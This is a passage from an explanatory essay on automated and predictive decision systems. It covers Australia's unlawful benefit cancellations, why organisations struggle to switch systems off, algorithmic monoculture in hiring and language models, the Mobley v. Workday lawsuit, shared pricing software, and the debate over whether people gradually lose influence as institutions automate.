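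The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) traces this to assumptions that staff did not check. DEWR's policy team thought the amendment only supported existing practice. It assumed the department's lawyers knew how the software worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the amendment. Services Australia did ask about the change from "must" to "may" and called a discussion "critically important", but seems to have accepted DEWR's assurance that nothing needed to change. Staff who ran later quality checks missed the error because they shared the misunderstanding.

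In September 2023, outside lawyers advising DEWR on another matter warned it that the cancellations might be unlawful. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on July 4, 2024, about ten months after the warning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman is unsure whether DEWR should have paused them immediately, but concludes that once it had the draft, it should have acted well before July.

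The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations, which affected 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but on average 16% of people using the employment service. Another 45 people lost payments after the July pause, under a separate provision that DEWR did not pause until September. Information Age reports 1,009 people, the total of both groups.

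Dependence on software can't explain the delay. The 985 cancellations averaged about 36 a month, in a service with more than 600,000 job seekers. An official was already reviewing each case for a reasonable excuse and could have considered one more question. DEWR could also have stopped cancelling benefits at any time, and the only immediate effect would have been that a few dozen people a month kept them. DEWR seems to have had no rule requiring someone to suspend a system while its legality was in doubt.

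Restarting the penalties lawfully has proved much harder. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the software in 2025 and could not vouch for the software's decisions. Programmers' fixes for two earlier faults in 2023 had introduced a third, which led to 99 wrongful penalties. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, staff were still sending letters that threatened people with cancellation. The government has set aside A$44 million for repairs, and The Point (2026) reports that most of it will pay for human decision-makers.

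DEWR resumed two parts of the framework on October 26, 2026, including cancellations for people who don't get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026) commits the department to adding safeguards, including human involvement in key decisions, before it resumes the rest, which he expects to happen in early 2027. Parliament also required DEWR in 2022 to establish digital protections for job seekers, and these are still in draft.

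Other countries manage with less automation. A review for DEWR compared the framework with those of New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden. InnovationAus' *Australia's automated compliance tech a global outlier* reports that none of these countries relies heavily on automation, and that they use it mostly for analysis, not to enforce penalties.

### How organisations come to depend on a system

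DEWR could easily pause the cancellations because it could keep paying people instead. Stopping a system is harder when it does work that has to continue, such as sorting claims or reading scans.

A system can be hard to switch off partly because staff can lose the skills they would need to work without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, which covered four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

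The decline is worrying because these doctors were experienced. But patients weren't assigned at random, and the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. The study also covers only 19 doctors and a few months, so it can't show whether the loss would grow or how quickly practice would reverse it. If the effect is real, a hospital that switched off its AI could do worse for a time than it did before buying it.

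Other software can also come to depend on the system's output. Suppose the benefit agency's payment software releases money only after it receives a fraud score. Switching off the model would then delay all 10,000 claims, including the 8,860 that the model would have let through. The agency may not know about every such link. In 2015 David Sculley and colleagues at Google warned of "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without its maintainers knowing. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations could drop a chatbot much more easily than an algorithm embedded in a bureaucracy, because more depends on the algorithm's output.

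Contracts can keep a bad system running. In 2006, Indiana gave IBM a ten-year contract worth more than $1 billion to automate its welfare applications. Thousands of people wrongly lost food stamps, health cover and other benefits. Redden and colleagues report that the company still expected the state to honour the contract. Indiana cancelled it in 2009, and the two sides then spent about a decade in court.

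Budgets can also make a system hard to switch off, since a government that has planned around its savings would have to find that money elsewhere. South Africa's Treasury objects that the High Court expected it to budget for about 18 million eligible people instead of the current 8 to 10 million, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*. The Treasury's budget therefore assumes that about half of those eligible will not receive the grant. According to allAfrica, the campaigners who brought the case accuse the government of deliberately using administrative barriers to keep spending low.

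The Treasury says that complying with the ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year. Dropping the checks would account for roughly R36–44 billion of that, the difference between paying R370 a month to 18 million people, which would cost about R80 billion a year, and paying it to 8 to 10 million. The rest presumably comes from other parts of the ruling, such as the order to increase the grant. Even R36 billion a year gives a government a strong reason to defend a system that wrongly turns people away.

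Once an organization relies on a system, it often keeps no other way to do the work. After courts ruled against formulas for allocating care, officials scrambled to develop a new process and train human assessors. If the benefit agency switched off its fraud model without a plan, it could still investigate 1,140 claims, but choosing them at random would uncover about 23 frauds instead of 160. One caseworker would need about three years to spend half an hour on every claim the agency receives, rather than only those 1,140. A simple written rule would probably do much better than random selection, but someone would have to write and test it before the model was switched off.

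Finally, a system's past decisions usually stand after it is switched off. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, the organisation did not reopen them. Employers did not look again at the CVs their software had rejected, for example. England's exam boards were an exception, as was Idaho, which agreed to restore people's earlier care budgets. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others. The Dutch government compensated people more widely after its childcare benefit scandal, offering €30,000 to each family it had wrongly accused.

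By December 1, 2025, Australia had paid about A$873,000 in compensation to 604 of the 964 people whose benefits it had cancelled unlawfully, or roughly A$1,450 each. But DEWR first decided from its own records who had suffered a loss, and people who disagreed had to produce evidence about events up to three years old. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this unfair because the agencies had made the mistake. DEWR began sending a new round of invitations to claim in October 2026.

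### Quiet endings and the cost of stopping

These cases may make stopping look harder than it usually is. Organisations often drop software without any campaign, and researchers who look for controversies will mostly miss those decisions. The Guardian reported in 2020 that about 20 British councils had stopped using algorithms in areas such as benefits and child welfare. In 2025 it reported that ministers had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes for the welfare system. S&P Global Market Intelligence surveyed more than 1,000 companies in 2025, and 42% said they had abandoned most of their AI projects.

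The survey suggests that companies quietly abandon hundreds of projects, but many of these never got past testing, and they include AI of every kind. An organisation can easily drop a pilot because its old process is still running. Google could similarly end Flu Trends without much disruption because the CDC was still counting doctor visits. The abandoned projects are therefore good evidence that organisations can stop using a system early, but weaker evidence that they can stop once it has replaced the old process.

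Stopping a useful system also harms people. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers while doing 44% less reading. If a clinic withdrew the software after cutting its staff to match, the remaining radiologists would have nearly 80% more reading to do and would probably find fewer cancers. England's decision to replace an algorithm's exam grades with teachers' grades was popular, but it caused problems for universities. Teachers had graded generously, and about 38% of A-level grades in 2020 were A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before. Universities had to find places for many more students who had met their offers.

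Critics can also stop a system that might have worked. Redden and colleagues praise New Zealand's government for listening to objections in 2015 and dropping its plan to predict which children were at risk of abuse. The decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time, but in the American child-protection trial described earlier, showing staff a risk score seems to have protected children. Cancelling such a tool is therefore not automatically the cautious choice, though the trial doesn't show that New Zealand's plan would have succeeded.

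Whether to switch off a system, like whether to adopt one, depends largely on the alternative. If a system cuts off benefits, officials can switch it off and keep paying people while they investigate, which costs money but leaves nobody destitute. A hospital that uses a system to help doctors find disease may do less harm by keeping that system running under closer supervision until it has a better one.

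### Designing a system that can be stopped

The best way to prepare for switching a system off is to practise working without it. Google's engineers do this with Chubby, an internal service that other programs use to coordinate their work. Chubby was so reliable that other teams built products that failed without it. If it has too little unplanned downtime in a quarter, the engineers briefly switch it off on purpose, which exposes those products before a serious failure does. Every few months, a benefit agency could similarly process one day's claims without its fraud model.

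In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots' manual flying was rusty but mostly adequate. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. This suggests that staff such as caseworkers should practise judging a whole case from the file, since filling in the old forms would exercise little of the skill they would need without the system.

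If a system's approval has an expiry date, those who want to keep the system must show that it still works and is still legal. Otherwise the approval lapses after, say, three years, or whenever the relevant law changes. A review under such a rule might have caught Australia's error in 2022, if the reviewer had read the new law instead of relying on DEWR's summary. The closest evidence comes from American "sunset" laws, under which government agencies expire unless legislators renew them. Dozens of states adopted these laws in the 1970s and early 1980s, but several later repealed or suspended them because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies. Expiry dates are probably worth the effort only for systems that can do serious harm, and only if the reviewer has no stake in renewal.

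Staged withdrawal means switching a system off for some cases first. Suppose the benefit agency handles a random 1,000 of its 10,000 claims without the model. With the model, it would investigate 114 of these and find 16 frauds. Choosing 114 at random would find about two, so if its caseworkers choose no worse than chance, the agency would miss at most about 14 more frauds. The caseworkers would keep their skills, and the agency would learn how much the model adds. If they find 12 frauds without it, the agency could switch it off and miss only about four more frauds per 1,000 claims. Medical researchers use a similar design when they take some patients off a drug at random to see whether it is still helping. Public agencies have little experience of withdrawing predictive systems this way, so the practical drawbacks are unclear.

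An organisation needs exit clauses in its contract before it becomes dependent on the system. These should let the organisation leave without a large penalty if the system fails an agreed test, and require the vendor to hand over records in a usable form and keep the service running during the switch. The EU's Data Act has given customers of cloud services some of these rights since September 2025. A customer can switch provider with no more than two months' notice, and the old provider must normally complete the move within 30 days. It is too early to tell whether more customers will leave as a result, and the law doesn't help organisations replace staff who have left.

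An exit clause could also make vendors pay part of the cost of correcting past decisions. Arkansas paid the full settlement to the three people whose home care it had cut, with no contribution from interRAI, the organisation that had developed the formula.

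## Whether widespread use creates a problem of its own

Most safeguards for predictive systems involve checking one system at a time, but some harms appear only when many organisations use the same system or many people act on the same prediction. For example, an auditor could test ten employers' hiring tools, find each one acceptable, and miss that all ten reject the same people.

### When employers share a model

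Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and someone applies to all ten. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject this person is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If they share one model and one threshold, the chance is 1 in 2. Each employer rejects half its applicants either way, so an audit of any one of them would look the same.

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones. The term comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a region's crops if every farmer plants the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can harm employers as well as applicants, even without a sudden failure comparable to a crop disease. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order.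 Each firm can rely on its own recruiter or on a more accurate ranking that its rival can also use.

For example, suppose that one of three candidates is outstanding. A recruiter ranks that candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The software does better, ranking the candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%.

| What the firms use | Each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate | Chance that one of them does |
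|---|---|---|
| Two separate recruiters | 44% | 88% |
| One recruiter, one software ranking | 40.5% with the recruiter, 50.5% with the software | 91% |
| The same software ranking | 42.5% | 85% |

Each firm is better off using the software whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and both do worse than if neither had. This happens because a second recruiter may spot someone the first one missed, while a second firm using the same ranking repeats its mistakes. In this example, sharing the software would beat using two recruiters if it ranked the best candidate first more than 76% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that in its own hiring model, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

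### Counting the people every system fails

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures the overlap by dividing the share of people whom all the systems fail by the share they would all fail if their errors were independent. For the ten employers using one model, the ratio is 512. In the paper's experiments, models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. Building on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, and for photographs the models trained from scratch overlapped most. A regulator therefore can't work out the overlap just by listing what the systems have in common.

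Commercial products also tend to fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon on 11 datasets. On one set of voice recordings, three products had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed on 12.9%. When one company improved its product, on average only 10% of the improvement came on cases its rivals had also got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases it could have fixed. Competition therefore did little for people whom every product failed. Relying on human judgement doesn't guarantee variety either, since on images of skin disease, dermatologists' results were more alike than the models' were.

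The best evidence about real applicants comes from pymetrics, a company that screens them with online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses its records on 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, compared with the roughly 3% expected if decisions had been independent at the average rejection rate of 42%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 1 in 1,000, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused people's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them throughout that time.

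Shared software may not have caused all of this overlap. Bommasani and colleagues compare their data with an earlier study that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, where rejections overlapped no more than chance would predict. But the fictitious applicants were equally appealing by design, whereas real applicants differ in ways that many employers would notice. The pymetrics records contain no separate measure of ability, so nobody can say how many of the people rejected everywhere they applied would have done the jobs well. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, so none of them was shut out completely.

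The same records show how pooling data can hide discrimination. Across all positions, the models recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white applicants, above the usual 80% warning line. But in 10.6% of individual positions, the ratio was significantly below that line. An audit that merges many employers' data, as some of New York City's hiring audits do, could miss all of these cases.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

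Employers that buy from different vendors may still get similar decisions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made the same errors more often, even when different companies had built them.

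Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate real CVs, and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used a mix of models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' decisions had been independent.

Some of this agreement comes from the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten fairly small open models before and after those stages, and found that the share of applicants whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. The models had become better at matching qualifications to jobs, but eight of the ten had also shifted against older applicants. An employer that changed models to escape this bias would therefore probably find it in the new one too.

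### Whether rejection by everyone is a separate wrong

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman made the main moral argument in a 2022 article, *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They think an arbitrary decision by one employer is usually not a serious wrong. People rejected by one firm because of the font on their CVs can apply elsewhere, but if most employers use software with the same quirk, the software shuts them out of much of working life for no good reason. The wrong doesn't depend on race or sex, so discrimination law may not cover it. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to the decisions.

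In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that sharing a model doesn't change the number of jobs. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on the harm to employers.) If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten go without whether or not employers share a model. The calculation about ten employers counts people who fail a screening test, but an employer that still has a vacancy can move down its list. Kim and colleagues found some support for this view. In simulations where each firm filled one job, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the top candidates could choose among several offers. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when everyone uses a single ranking.

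Their reply is a good answer to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but it is weaker on how long the same people stay unemployed. Suppose the 90 jobs come open every year and the candidates stay the same. A shared, unchanging ranking leaves out the same ten people each time. If employers chose at random each year, a given candidate's chance of missing out five years running would be 1 in 100,000. Real employers fall in between, because they partly agree about who is good. The reply also applies poorly to lending, because lenders have no fixed number of loans to give. If they all approve anyone above a threshold and share a model that wrongly scores someone below it, that person gets no loan, and nobody else necessarily gets one instead.

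### Mobley v. Workday

A federal lawsuit in California may decide whether people rejected by many employers can hold the vendor of those employers' hiring software responsible. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and none hired him. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that a rejection at that hour on a weekend made him suspect that no human had read his application. He sued Workday in February 2023.

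In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue, partly on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent. Without that theory, applicants might have to pursue each employer separately. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join together, and more than 15,000 did. In June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed even for applicants and jobs outside the state, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent everyone the tools had screened. They argue that individual lawsuits would be unrealistically expensive and complex (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

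On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse, and to break up the age group as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features, that each customer configures them, and that there is no evidence they were applied to most of the 15,000. It also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications end in rejection or silence, so that similarity alone is weak evidence about what the software did. The point would be strong if the rejection rates were also the same.

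Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate. Her ruling will depend partly on whether hundreds of differently configured installations count as one system. If she breaks up the group suing over age discrimination, its members can still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Each would then start with evidence of only their own rejections, which would make a pattern across employers hard to detect.

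### Route advice that slows everyone down

Navigation apps can cause a collective problem even when every prediction is correct. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning. The northern route starts with a narrow bridge and continues on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route starts with a wide road that also always takes 45 minutes and ends with a narrow bridge. Crossing either bridge takes one minute for every 100 drivers who use it. The drivers split evenly, so each bridge takes 20 minutes and every trip takes 65 minutes.

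Then an app finds a two-minute shortcut through residential streets, from the end of the first bridge to the start of the second. The first driver to try it needs only 20 + 2 + 20 = 42 minutes, so the app recommends it to everyone. Once all 4,000 drivers cross both bridges, the trip takes 40 + 2 + 40 = 82 minutes, which is 17 minutes longer than before the shortcut. Nobody can save time by going back to an old route, because that would now take 85 minutes.

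The mathematician Dietrich Braess described this paradox in 1968, and Kleinberg and Raghavan compare their hiring result to it. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed in 2018 that on some road networks, learning about extra routes can lengthen drivers' own journeys. This can't happen on other networks, and advice that steers drivers around a blocked road can help. An app could avoid the problem by sending some drivers on slower routes, but those drivers would have a reason to switch to a rival app.

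Diverted traffic harms people who live along a shortcut, and measures of travel time don't include that harm. Leonia, a small town in New Jersey near the George Washington Bridge, had so many diverted drivers that in January 2018 it closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour, with fines of $200. A state court struck down the restrictions that August because the town had not obtained the state's approval. Leonia complained about traffic in the town, which doesn't prove that navigation apps slowed the drivers down.

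### Pricing software that competitors share

Shared software can also raise prices. Suppose two landlords each let 100 similar flats at $2,000 a month. If one raises the rent to $2,100 and ten tenants leave for the other building, that landlord's monthly income falls from $200,000 to $189,000. If both raise the rent, only two tenants leave each building because nowhere nearby is cheaper, and each landlord collects $205,800. Neither would raise the rent alone, but if both follow the same software's advice, they can raise it together without speaking to each other.

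In August 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, accusing it of helping them coordinate prices. The lawsuit alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on their rents and leases, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage replied that landlords can reject its recommendations and that the software sometimes recommends lower rents. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated that coordination through such software added about $25 a month to the rent of affected flats. In 2024, White House economists estimated $70, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

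In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement without admitting wrongdoing or paying a fine. The company would have to stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. It would also have to redesign features that discouraged price cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor.

Removing the private data may not solve the whole problem. In a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, simple pricing algorithms competing in a simulation learned to keep prices high without communicating. A later study of German petrol stations found that where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software. That pattern is hard to explain if the software only helps each station run its own business better.

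American competition law mostly requires proof of an agreement, and that proof is hard to find when companies only subscribe to the same pricing software. Three states changed their laws in late 2025. California's law applies to almost any product. It bans using shared pricing software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and it bans pressuring another business to adopt the software's recommendations. A seller that chooses to follow the software without any agreement may still be within the law. New York's law covers only housing but is stricter. It bars landlords from setting rents on the advice of software that pools several landlords' data, even if the data are public. RealPage has challenged that law as a restriction on free speech. Connecticut's law also covers only housing, and applies only to software that uses competitors' non-public data. All three laws concern what sellers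 know about each other, unlike the surveillance-pricing laws, which concern what sellers know about their customers.

### Whether people gradually lose influence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues take the worry about widespread use much further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. A state needs workers who pay taxes and officials who carry out its policies, and those people can strike, resign or refuse. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition pushes institutions to keep replacing people, since a company that keeps slower human decision-makers can lose to one that doesn't. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people's influence in another, because a company that no longer depends on workers can use its wealth to influence the laws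 that might have protected them. All of this can happen without an AI system seeking power or an organisation making an obviously bad decision.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on *Against Predictive Optimization*, made a very different forecast the same year in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will be similarly slow to hand consequential decisions to AI, that regulation and liability will slow them further, and that many jobs will shift towards supervising AI. On this view, there is time to notice and correct failures.

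AI has become much more capable since both papers appeared, which weakens any forecast that relies on technical limits. The main disagreement is about whether institutions become better or worse at correcting their systems as they rely on them more. This matters more than the speed of change, since people could lose influence slowly.

The cases so far give some support to both sides. Australia took away its aged-care assessors' power to override a funding algorithm, and its employment department kept cancelling benefits for about ten months after lawyers warned that this might be illegal. But Amsterdam abandoned its fraud model after a pilot, and Dutch judges stopped SyRI. These cases all attracted attention, so they can't show which outcome is more common.

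A better test would select a few hundred agencies and companies before anyone knew of a problem, then follow them for ten years. Researchers would record how long each took to fix a serious fault after learning of it, how often an objection from the person affected changed a decision, and whether staff could still do the work without the system. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, these measures will worsen as organisations automate more, even in well-run ones. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, organisations will learn from each other's failures, and later adopters will correct faults sooner. Even this would test only part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Their larger claim concerns a time when a benefit agency might not depend on its staff and on taxpayers, whereas an agency with a fraud model still depends on both.

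### Who would oversee the combined effect

No regulator has the job of checking whether different employers' systems reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to get vendors' records, which can show one applicant's results at many employers. Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so counting vendors wouldn't be enough. A regulator could also keep a confidential set of, say, 1,000 realistic applications, run them through every major product each year, and publish how many fail everywhere. As a partial precedent, the EU now directly supervises technology suppliers that many banks depend on, though mainly because a failure at one could disrupt them all.

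A person rejected everywhere also needs someone to complain to, but each employer can truthfully say it made only one decision, and the vendor can say it made none. American credit law handles this better, because a lender that refuses someone over a credit report must name the agency that supplied it, and the person can dispute an error with that agency instead of with every lender. In January 2026 job applicants sued Eightfold, another hiring vendor, arguing that the same law should cover its scores. If they are right, applicants could see and dispute a score that affects them at one employer after another. This would help them correct false information, but it wouldn't help when a model draws a bad conclusion from accurate facts.

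The remaining question is whether people must always have a way to get a decision without a prediction. An opt-out at one employer does little for someone whom every other employer scores. Opting out can also count against applicants if employers assume that only people with low scores would do it. Random exceptions avoid that problem because nobody has to ask for them. Suppose the ten employers that share a model each give a human reviewer 5% of the applications it rejects, chosen at random. Someone the model rejects at all ten would then have a 40% chance that a person reads at least one of their applications. An employer whose model rejects 500 of 1,000 applicants would have to read 25 more applications, and it would learn something about the good candidates its model misses.

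A 40% chance is not enough for benefits and other essential services, because a claimant usually has only one agency to apply to. These services have to offer the alternative to everyone who asks, as South Africa's High Court required when it ordered the government to accept grant applications in person. The agency would need to keep enough trained staff for those cases and make sure that people who choose this route don't wait longer or face more suspicion than other claimants.
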